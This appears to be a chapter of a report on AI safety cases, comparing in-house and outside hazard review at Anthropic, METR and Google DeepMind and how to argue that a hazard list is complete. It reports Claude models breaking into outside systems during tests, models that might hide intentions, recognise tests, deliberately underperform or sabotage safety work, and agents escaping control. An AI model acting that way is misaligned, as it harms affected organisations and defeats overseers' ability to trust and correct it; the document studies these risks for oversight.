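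Each company has a person or group that can hold back a model. OpenAI's committee is the furthest from daily management, but it can act only on what employees tell it. People who know about a hazard may not pass it on, as happened at Boeing.

All three companies also pay many employees partly in shares. Suppose a reviewer owns $3 million of stock, and a two-month delay to a model would reduce the company's value by 2%. The delay would cost the reviewer $60,000 on paper. This financial incentive is probably weaker at Google, where most of the profit comes from other products. A company could remove much of the incentive by paying its reviewers in cash, but their colleagues and careers there could still influence their judgment.

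These teams also do not clearly meet the old type B rules, which barred a company's own inspectors from designing what they inspected. Safety researchers at AI companies often develop the training methods and tests whose results they later judge.

### What insiders can do, and why some have left

Insiders know where a company keeps its records and can search them immediately. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Staff found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). They later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan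 flagged 9.2 million of these, which Claude then reviewed. An outside team would have struggled to organise a search of that size.

The same episode also shows the risk of relying on insiders alone. The first search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing the records for an outsider exposed the gap before METR had examined anything. But outsiders can cause hazards too, since a single outside partner had built the tests in all four incidents.

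In-house reviewers can be frank. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report includes a review by Claude, which disclosed that senior staff had argued both for and against raising the company's estimate of the risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter reported that Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2025 internal review, has publicly put the risk of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, while judging current models low-risk. Hubinger is presumably willing to say such things at work too.

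Other insiders have concluded that speaking frankly inside the company is not enough. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety because falling behind would be too damaging. According to Digital Market Reports, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left by early October and called the company's culture "broken".

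OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. Anthropic committed in September to stronger outside assessment of its models and safety practices. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier companies.

A resignation shows that someone with inside knowledge has lost confidence in a company, but not that the company's list of hazards is incomplete. Colleagues who stayed may have seen the same evidence and judged it differently. Benton's argument about competition is more relevant to independence, because commercial pressure can leave even honest staff too little time to search for hazards.

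The people most worried about a model are probably among the most likely to think of new ways it could cause harm. If they all followed Bengio's advice and left, outside reviewers would gain expertise, but a less worried team would write the first list of hazards. This would be worthwhile only if the outsiders could see enough of the company's work to make up for the loss.

### What METR found at Anthropic

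METR's first full review of an Anthropic risk report covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had listed nine routes by which a model could sabotage its work and set up a later catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or hiding weaknesses in code. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers received the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from alignment tests, the internal evidence behind an earlier decision about Opus 4's autonomy, and answers to their questions.

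METR agreed that the risk was very low, and that low risk on each of the nine routes meant low risk of sabotage overall. The second point is in effect a claim that the list of routes was complete, but METR did not describe any search of its own for a tenth. On two of the nine, it found that Anthropic had considered how a model might carry out safety research badly but had paid too little attention to how it might steer the research in an unhelpful direction.

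Early in the review, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. One was that training had not penalised the model for writing about misbehaviour in its reasoning. A model under that pressure might learn to misbehave without mentioning it. Anthropic first answered that any such pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR had no special knowledge of the training, but it asked about something Anthropic had not checked thoroughly.

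METR also wanted to compare the company's answers with what employees believed. Anthropic asked for volunteers, but by publication METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's answers. If one in ten knowledgeable employees knew of a contradiction, a single interview would have a 10% chance of reaching one of them, and ten interviews would have about a 65% chance. These figures assume that volunteers are typical, but employees with bad news may be less likely to volunteer.

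The final review contained three significant objections:

- A model might hide bad intentions by habit, without first reasoning about it in writing.
- It might recognise a test without any visible sign, so good behaviour in tests could mean less than Anthropic thought.
- Anthropic had not explained how it decided that some kinds of sabotage would be too complex for the model.

METR did not think these objections changed the conclusion, largely because the model's abilities were so limited. An earlier draft had contained six significant and 17 minor issues. The final version had three significant and nine minor ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in the meantime. Both models were already in use, so the review could improve the argument but not delay their release.

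In March 2026 METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. It again saw the draft internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic then sent a revised report, which METR also reviewed. METR found the evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in places. METR was more critical of another Anthropic report, which argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from models automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company had not adequately supported this claim. METR's access evidently did not depend on always agreeing with Anthropic.

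The October 2026 review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, had narrower access and used only the internal version of the August report. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. That conclusion becomes less reliable as models improve. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

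The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful, fully independent outsider with only the public report would therefore have been too optimistic. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review. It did not do so, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a reviewer who knows about a veto may soften a criticism without being asked.

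Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

The deeper access led to a sharper disagreement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR did not publish the review until November, and an early warning is useful only if someone acts on it early.

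Readers have to take more of the latest findings on trust. In 2025 Anthropic's redactions were small, and METR considered them reasonable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that a year later the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state where they depended on redacted evidence. But it also reports that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and a second reader would be most useful for evidence of that kind.

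### A review of Google DeepMind from outside

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for using its Gemini 2.5 Pro model inside the company. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, roughly as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
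2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro did not show enough of these abilities.
3. Therefore it can't cause severe harm by scheming.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined the safety case with very little help from the developer. Six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or about four person-months. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Each reviewer first read the case alone and noted concerns, to avoid being influenced by the others.

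The team then made its own list of routes to harm, without using a hazard analysis from the developer. In some, the model causes harm directly, for example by attacking national infrastructure or disrupting Google's services. In others, it weakens the company's defences, either deliberately or because staff come to rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness. The reviewers also pointed out that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm even without scheming.

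They questioned step 1 because of these routes. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent unintended orders for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases somebody had access to an important system and the usual checks failed, with no need for stealth.

The CrowdStrike example is a good one, but the Knight Capital example falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which was at least 100 deaths, thousands of casualties or losses of more than $1 billion. Both cases were accidents, so they show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, but not how often a model could do this on purpose without being stealthy. Even so, the CrowdStrike example is enough to show that step 1 needs better support than Google DeepMind gave it.

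The reviewers developed three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify using the model:

- The tests covered a narrow set of tasks, and Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was deliberately underperforming.
- The case relied on human oversight without describing it in practical terms. A model can work faster than people can check, and the people checking may be tired or trust it too much.
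- The case tested the product but offered no evidence about the organisation that would use it, which other safety-critical industries would expect.

They also found it unclear whether the case covered a person misusing a scheming model, and whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

Some of these criticisms may disappear with better access. The reviewers did not know whether Google DeepMind had a full hazard analysis or a detailed description of the system, because the company had published neither. They also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on a release or meant it only as research. They judged the safety case by the standard for a release decision, which would be too harsh for an exploratory paper.

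The reviewers also brought their own assumptions. They set out to show that the system was unsafe, which helps counter a developer's optimism but may produce too many objections. Many of their criticisms were that the case did not follow Assurance 2.0, a method that one of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, had helped create. Another outside team might have cared less about the format and found different problems.

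### Which findings needed distance and which needed access

| Finding | What it depended on |
|---|---|
| Training may have put more pressure on Opus 4's reasoning than Anthropic thought | Access to people who could check the training, and an outsider to ask |
| Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested | Access to withheld examples |
| A fourth incident in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests | Access to old transcripts, which Anthropic was collecting for an outsider |
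| Anthropic's models may have crossed an early warning threshold | Access to internal data, and distance when interpreting it |
| Severe harm may not require stealth | Distance, since the counterexample was public |
| Google DeepMind's case did not clearly cover misuse combined with scheming | Distance, since the published case was enough |

Access mostly helped reviewers find facts that weakened a claim the developer had already made. Distance from the developer was more useful for questioning how it had framed the problem, including which harms were in scope and which abilities a dangerous model would need. A claim to have identified every hazard is especially vulnerable to framing errors, because a team will not find a hazard that its framing excludes, however carefully it works through its list.

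The evidence for this pattern comes from only two developers, and nobody ran a comparison. An engineer at Google DeepMind could have thought of CrowdStrike, and perhaps one did. The overlap between Anthropic's internal review and METR's review of the same report can't be used to estimate what both missed, because METR saw a draft of the internal review soon after it started. Next time, both groups could file their objections before either sees the other's, which would take almost no extra work.

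### How independent are the outsiders?

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets the condition that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments in August 2026, so it is unlikely to need fees from any one developer, though its independence could still be in question if its donors own shares in AI companies. Operational independence is harder to achieve, because reviewers who work in Anthropic's offices and on its computers can't easily continue if the company asks them to leave.

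Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR.

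The point about authority is persuasive, and a law or a fixed-term contract could address it. The social ties are also a problem, but METR's record is some evidence that it can criticize Anthropic despite them. METR said publicly that one of Anthropic's conclusions lacked adequate support and that Anthropic's models may have crossed a threshold. The auditors in Gujarat were not this critical of the factories that hired them. But each time, METR agreed that the current risk was low, or at least did not say it was high, so nobody has seen what would happen if it concluded that Anthropic had to withdraw a profitable model.

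Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could check. An AI reviewer therefore has to use judgement where an accountant could apply accounting rules, and even an independent reviewer can judge wrongly. This is a good reason to publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that other experts can dispute the reviewer's conclusions as well as the company's.

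*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for how much an audit can establish. Auditors at the lower levels rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine one system, while those at the higher levels assume less and examine the whole organisation.

| Level | What it means | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice | A baseline for frontier AI |
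| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Greater assurance than level 2, but not yet feasible | Research and trials |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company; not yet feasible | Research and trials |

METR's October 2026 review relied on Anthropic's own report, so it was probably no higher than level 1. The new arrangement comes closer to level 2. No audit can yet reach level 4, so a safety case shouldn't claim that outside review has ruled out deception.

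Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They call for research into ways of paying auditors that don't make them dependent on the companies they audit. They want an audit's conclusions to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, and a separate body to check the auditors. The proposals are sensible, and several resemble the changes that worked in Gujarat. However, the paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that could expect more work if companies adopted the proposals.

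Their proposal for cooling-off periods would apply to people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditors. Benton's move from Anthropic's safety team to METR shows the difficulty with this. Somebody who has just left a company knows which records to ask for and which official answers to doubt, but may also have friends there and may have to judge work they helped with. A year away would weaken those ties but also leave the person's knowledge out of date. A better rule might let new recruits advise their colleagues at once, provided they disclose any shares, do not judge work they took part in, and wait a year before signing off a review of their former employer.

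Security is another reason for companies to hesitate to give outside reviewers access. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Having reviewers work on the developer's own computers reduces this risk but makes them more dependent on the developer.

Outside reviewers can examine several companies, an advantage no in-house team has. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of AI agents escaping control inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. A reviewer who learns of a near miss at one company can ask the next whether the same thing could happen there, if the confidentiality terms allow it.

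Disclosure makes all these conflicts easier to judge, and the AI Evaluator Forum has a disclosure standard for outside assessments, AEF-1. Readers need to know at least what the reviewers saw, who paid them, who could change or block the report, and whether missing evidence affected the conclusions. METR answers most of these questions at the start of its recent reviews.

### What the rules require

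The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to use independent outside evaluators for their most capable models, unless a model is about as safe as one that has already passed assessment or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter a good deal, because the Frontier Model Forum reports a shortage of qualified people. This shortage is also a fair argument against making outside review compulsory for every model at once.

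California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, so a developer that used none could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar.

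According to Anthropic, companies have pledged in a separate accord with the White House to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose, by 15 December 2026, how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, including who would pay them.

None of these rules requires an outsider to search for hazards missing from a developer's list. The Code comes closest, but its outside evaluators mainly measure risks already identified. A developer could therefore comply with all of these rules and still have nobody independent to challenge its claim that the list is complete. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* does at least make such a claim explicitly, and an outside reviewer could start with the short passage arguing that its threat modelling is sufficient.

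### Dividing the work

In the table below, a separated in-house unit is one that has no part in training or selling the model. A board committee appoints its head and sets its budget, its staff receive no shares or bonuses that depend on releases, and it can send its reports to outside reviewers without asking management.

| Task | In-house team | Separated in-house unit | Outside people |
|---|---|---|---|
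| Listing hazards | Leads, because it knows the model, its training and its users | Writes its own list before seeing the team's | Supply missing expertise and write their own lists |
| Challenging the list | Answers questions and hands over records, but does not choose what the challengers examine | Leads on questions that need daily access, such as whether training logs support a claim | Lead on scope, definitions and missing routes to harm |
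| Judging the case | May correct factual errors | Gives a written opinion, which the outsiders receive unedited | Judge whether the case supports the release, before it happens |

For the bug-fixing agent, the in-house team would know that training had rewarded tidy summaries. The separated unit could search the logs for actions that the summaries left out. An outsider might ask why the list covered only harm to customers, when volunteers who maintain other people's software would also receive the agent's fixes. The outsiders should write down the ways they think the agent could cause harm before they read the company's list, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case did.

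Outside reviewers should be able to affect the release. Management could keep the final decision, but if it goes ahead against their advice, it should have to give the board its reasons in writing and disclose publicly that it overruled the reviewers. Without such a rule, the company could commission an excellent review and ignore it.

A full outside review of every update would be too slow. The Google DeepMind review took three months, and a coding agent may change several times in that period. The company could commission a full review once a year and whenever the agent gains a major new ability or permission. For smaller updates, the separated unit could check whether the assumptions still hold and send its reasoning to the outside reviewers, who would have a week to object.

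If a company can pay outsiders to do only one of the three jobs, the outsiders should judge the safety case and spend part of their time looking for missing hazards. Specialists hired to fill gaps in the hazard list do not count as independent judges of that list afterwards, even if they have never been employees. If no qualified outsider is available, the separated unit can judge the case instead, but the company should state in the safety case that the judgement was internal.

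## Writing and judging the competence claim in a safety case

Once the team and the outside reviewers have finished, somebody has to explain in the safety case why readers should trust the hazard list. Where that explanation goes matters, because the team's skill is only a reason to believe that password theft, and every other serious hazard, is on the list that the rest of the safety case deals with. It does not make the bug-fixing agent less likely to leak a customer's password.

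### Where the claim belongs

*A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, by Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, recommends writing two linked arguments. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and how the developer has dealt with each hazard. Claims about people and procedures belong in the confidence argument, which explains why readers should believe the safety argument. Mixing the two tends to produce a long, rambling argument whose weaknesses are easy to overlook.

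Hawkins and colleagues draw their arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram with a differently shaped box for each kind of statement. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation. For the bug-fixing agent, the main boxes would contain:

- a goal: the agent is acceptably safe for customers to use
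- a strategy: argue over each hazard on the list
- a context: the hazard list, version 6
- sub-goals: the company has controlled hidden instructions in bug reports, misleading summaries and so on
- solutions: the test results and other evidence for each sub-goal

By drawing a line from the strategy to the hazard list, the author asserts that the list is right for this system and contains no important errors. Hawkins and colleagues mark this line with a small black rectangle, called an assurance claim point, and attach a confidence argument to it. The competence claim belongs in that argument. Their example is an insulin pump with five listed hazards, including infection and electric shock. One of its claim points is that the list is complete and correct, but the one they work out in detail concerns the pump's design documents, so the paper is a good guide to where the competence claim goes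 but not to how to write it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Their method builds a case from claims, arguments and evidence, and they want each step to be deductive, so that the main claim must be true if the claims below it are. Controlling 40 hazards does not make the agent safe if there is a forty-first, so the case needs a side-claim that the list is complete. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, add that this side-claim must also cover hazards in combination, and suggest supporting it with evidence that somebody diligently applied a well-accepted method of hazard analysis. The Richmond refinery's team used an accepted method too, so the evidence also has to cover who took part and what they knew.

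Someone in a hurry could read a GSN safety argument without opening the confidence argument. The side-claim is harder to ignore because the conclusion does not follow without it. Even an author who prefers GSN should therefore state the completeness claim on the same page as the hazards.

### An argument for the bug-fixing agent

The company could claim that its search was good enough that the list for release 4 is unlikely to be missing a hazard that could cause serious harm. The table gives the part of the argument about people, with invented details, and its last column gives a defeater for each sub-claim. A full version would also need claims about the method and the description of the system.

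| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Right fields: the searchers covered every field in the competence table | The table, dated before anyone proposed names; attendance at each session | No chemist took part |
| Tested skill: each searcher found at least 12 of 20 planted hazards | Marked tests from September 2026 | The tests used release 3, in which a person approved every fix |
| Sufficient distance: a board committee appointed two outside reviewers, who wrote their own lists before reading the company's | Contracts; dated lists | Both reviewers trained in the same laboratory |
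| Enough time and access: each reviewer had 20 working days, the training logs and a version without safeguards | Timesheets; a record of every request and reply | The company withheld the logs from the last two weeks of training |

These are all what Bloomfield and Rushby call undercutting defeaters, which weaken the link between the evidence and the claim. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a near miss in October that was not on the list.

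The company can remove two of the defeaters by repeating the tests on release 4 and handing over the missing logs. It can deal with the third by hiring another reviewer with a different background. If it can't find a chemist, it has to argue that the gap is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues would have it consider how likely a chemist would be to find something that contradicts the claim, and how much the rest of the safety case depends on there being nothing to find. The company can't justify the gap by pointing to a filter that blocks chemistry questions, because without a chemist, nobody on the team can tell whether the filter recognises the less familiar names for a compound.

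Some authors score a case by how many of its defeaters have been resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which resolving two of four defeaters scores 2|4. The score is easy to understand but also easy to inflate. A company could raise it to 22|24 by adding and answering 20 more doubts, all trivial, and still have no chemist. Reading the open defeaters is more informative than reading the score.

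Even if all four sub-claims were true, the main claim would follow only if teams like this rarely miss a serious hazard, and nobody has measured how often that happens with AI. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest keeping such a gap visible by adding a side-claim that amounts to "something missing here" and has no evidence attached. They intend this as a temporary measure while a system is under development, but in the competence claim it may have to stay for years.

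A weaker version might look like this:

> Fourteen experts, nine of them with doctorates, identified the agent's hazards in a series of workshops. They have 160 years of experience between them. Leading outside specialists reviewed the results.

All of this could be true, but a critic would have trouble finding anything in it to dispute. It leaves out which fields the experts covered, what they can do and what the specialists saw. It also goes straight from evidence to an implied conclusion. Feakins and colleagues make the same criticism of a published example for frontier AI, which gives evidence but no argument for its claim that the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

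Bloomfield and Rushby recommend comparing how likely the evidence is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. Suppose 95% of companies with complete hazard lists could write the paragraph above, and so could 90% of companies whose lists lack a serious hazard. A reader who initially saw a 50% chance that a serious hazard was missing should lower that only to 49% after reading the paragraph.

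The company could also have written that paragraph in ten minutes, after deciding to release the agent. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* lists after-the-fact assurance, treating the safety case as paperwork, and confirmation bias among the main weaknesses of current practice. The longer version is harder to write late because it depends on dated lists and records of requests that the company must keep during the work.

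### How much a clean review should count

Suppose 100 of 200 companies have a hazard list that lacks a serious hazard. A reader who doesn't know which companies these are should put the chance that any one list lacks a serious hazard at 50%. Each company then hires a reviewer who would catch the missing hazard 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The reviewers find nothing at the 100 companies with complete lists and nothing at 30 of the others. So 30 of the 130 clean reviews are wrong, and the chance of a missing hazard after a clean review is 23%.

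If poor access cuts the catch rate to 20%, the reviewer misses the hazard at 80 companies, so 80 of the 180 clean reviews, or 44%, are wrong. The same reviewer might write identical reports in both cases.

| Review that finds nothing | Catch rate | Chance that a serious hazard is missing |
|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 50% |
| One reviewer, poor access | 20% | 44% |
| One reviewer, good access | 70% | 23% |
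| Two reviewers, good access, same blind spots | 70% | 23% |
| Two reviewers, good access, independent | 91% | 8% |

*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) shows how much the overlap between two sources of evidence matters. If each source alone justifies 49% confidence in a claim, together they could justify anything from 49% to 98%, or 74% if they are independent.

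The same report has a formula for how doubt about the list affects the whole case. It multiplies the confidence that the list is complete by the average confidence that the developer has controlled the listed hazards, weighted by each hazard's share of the risk. In the report's example, that average is 90.5%, so 99% confidence in the list gives a result of 89.6%. The result would be about 70% with the 77% confidence that a good review supports in the table above, and about 50% with the 56% from a review with poor access. Better controls on the known hazards could never raise the last figure above 56%. These percentages measure how far the argument supports its conclusion, not the chance that no accident will happen, since a hazard can be missing from the list and never cause harm.

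Bloomfield and Rushby describe a study in which Graydon and Holloway took 12 proposed methods for calculating confidence in a safety argument, altered the proposers' own examples and got implausible results from every method. Bloomfield and Rushby believe their new formula avoids this problem because they first check the argument's logic separately. There is no agreed figure for how much confidence is enough, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) notes that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to propose their own thresholds. A company should set its threshold before the review, or it may accept whatever figure it gets.

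The catch rate is the hardest number to obtain. A reviewer who found 14 of 20 planted hazards has a measured rate of 70%, but with so few hazards the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The 23% in the example could then be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The catch rate for hazards that the company's own team missed is probably towards the low end of its range or below it, because those hazards are likely to be harder to find than the planted ones. Past reviews don't help much, because a reviewer usually learns of a serious miss only if it later causes harm, which may never happen. The rate also depends on the access and time that each company allows, so a reviewer can't simply carry it over from one company to the next.

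Since nobody knows the rate, it can be more useful to calculate how high it would have to be. For a clean review by a single reviewer to lower the chance of a missing hazard from 50% to 10%, the reviewer would have to catch 89% of such hazards. The better of the two hospital analyses described earlier anticipated only 66% of incidents. One clean review is therefore unlikely to justify a strong claim that the list is complete, however good the reviewer.

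### The dispute over evidence about people

Some engineers would give this kind of evidence little weight. *On Software Certification* points out that regulators test a baby walker against a standard for the product, but judge a pacemaker by generic standards for how companies develop software. It argues that certification focused on the product would make systems more dependable. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, see a "large inductive gap" between the integrity of software and the assurance that its development process provides, and would narrow it with an explicit argument about the software itself. The gap is even wider for evidence of competence, because it describes the people who carried out the process that identified a product's hazards.

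The National Academies' *Summary of a Workshop on Software Certification and Dependability* (2004) distinguishes evidence that people followed a process from evidence about the resulting system. Minutes and attendance lists are process evidence. They can show that a corrosion engineer attended the HAZOP, but they don't establish that the pipe is thick enough.

The main reply is that tests can't show what nobody thought to test. The company will test whether its agent obeys hidden instructions only if somebody has thought of them. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) says that testing alone is usually insufficient and that a case for dependable software will inevitably appeal to the development process, for example to show that customers are running the same software the developer tested.

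A catastrophic aircraft failure should happen no more than about once in a billion flying hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Regulators can still certify aircraft because engineers have good reasons for confidence before the final tests begin. If engineers are already 95% sure that the software has no critical faults, then after a period of testing without failures they can expect to go about ten times as long without one. However, much of that earlier confidence comes from analysing the software, which is evidence about the product rather than the people involved. The example therefore does not show that CVs can make up for the limits of testing.

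Feakins and colleagues side with the defenders. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not because it passed its tests. They think safety cases for frontier AI rely too heavily on tests of the finished model just before release, and they want the argument to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the model. Other researchers have implied that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture are relevant only for less capable systems. Feakins and colleagues suggest that these arguments matter more for capable systems, because a powerful system that nobody fully understands depends more on the organisation around it.

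They are also alert to "paper safety", in which a safety case rubber-stamps a decision. They discuss an objection from Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment, that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That is true of a good safety case, but a paragraph like the one about fourteen experts would justify Greenblatt's complaint. The argument in their own GSN example covers two hazardous events that they chose as illustrations. A developer who copied it would still have to give a reason to believe that the list of events was complete.

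The critics are right about hazards that are already on the list. If the agent hands over passwords in a test, the company can't answer by citing its security specialist's qualifications. But there is no direct test for the completeness claim, and evidence about the people who searched for hazards is some of the best available, though that doesn't make it strong. If open-ended testing keeps revealing hazards that were not on the list, readers should stop believing the competence claim, whoever was on the team.

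### Whether the decision-maker understands the list

A good argument is of little use if the person who approves the release doesn't understand it. In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) warns that faster development, less scrutiny and AI-written documents can produce safety cases that look coherent but that nobody understands. He proposes that decision-makers write a Personal Understanding Statement, a small safety case for the claim that they understand enough to make the decision.

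Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried this out over 12 weeks (*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, 2026). A team of four, with a team leader and Bloomfield in support, played the domain expert and the decision-maker at a fictional company. The company makes robots that work alongside people, and its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5.

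To show understanding, the decision-maker must be able to reason through the safety case, explain it, predict how changes would affect it, challenge it and revise it. The statement separates what the decision-maker understands directly from what they take on trust, and gives reasons for that trust. It also records what the decision-maker does not understand and whether the decision depends on it.

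The team eventually changed the decision so that, instead of approving the agent, the fictional company would decide whether to invest in more controls and evidence. The team also listed 18 defeaters. One challenged the claim that the team had identified all remaining risks, because using the agent might change how employees behave in ways that nobody can foresee. The team rated this defeater as severe and concluded that more evidence or better arguments could not resolve it, which is an unusually frank admission for a safety case.

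After mapping the routes to harm, the team compared its case with a British government report on insider threats, meaning harm by an organisation's own staff. This one report from another field was enough to reveal routes missing from the case. For example, the agent might influence employees to do harm, or give another attacker access to the company's systems.

The trial is weak evidence that the method leads to better decisions. Barrett and colleagues did not run the tests of understanding they had devised, there was no comparison team, and the method's inventor took part. Writing the statements did make team members admit that they did not fully understand a case they had built themselves. Barrett and colleagues also leave open how long a chain of trust can be. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. If the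 engineers lack a chemist, the chief executive may never find out.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can ask the company the following questions before reading the safety case closely. If an answer is worrying, the reviewer should assume a lower catch rate and give a clean result less weight, though the answer does not prove that the hazard list is incomplete. The sixth question is based on *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, which recommends that reviewers analyse the routes to harm themselves and compare their results with the developer's.

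| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| 1. Which claim in the safety case states that the hazard list is complete? | None: the case starts from the list and never defends it |
| 2. Who decided which harms count, and when? | The product team, after somebody had raised an awkward hazard |
| 3. Which fields did the search need, and which did it lack? | It lacked none, and the fields needed match the staff who were free |
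| 4. What has each searcher found in a test with known answers? | Nobody took one, but everyone is highly qualified |
| 5. Who can dismiss the reviewers or change their report? | The head of the project, or anyone whose bonus depends on the release |
| 6. Did the reviewers write their own list before they saw the company's? | No, they commented on the company's list |
| 7. What did the reviewers ask for and not receive? | Nobody kept a record of their requests |
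| 8. How many working days did they have, and what did they leave out? | "About three months", and they covered everything |
| 9. Which defeaters are still open, and who accepted them? | None are open, or the author of the case accepted them all |
| 10. What have tests and incidents revealed since that was not on the list? | Nobody can tell, because the company overwrote the old list |
| 11. Where does the person approving the release think a missing hazard is most likely, and why? | He or she has to ask the safety team, or an AI model |
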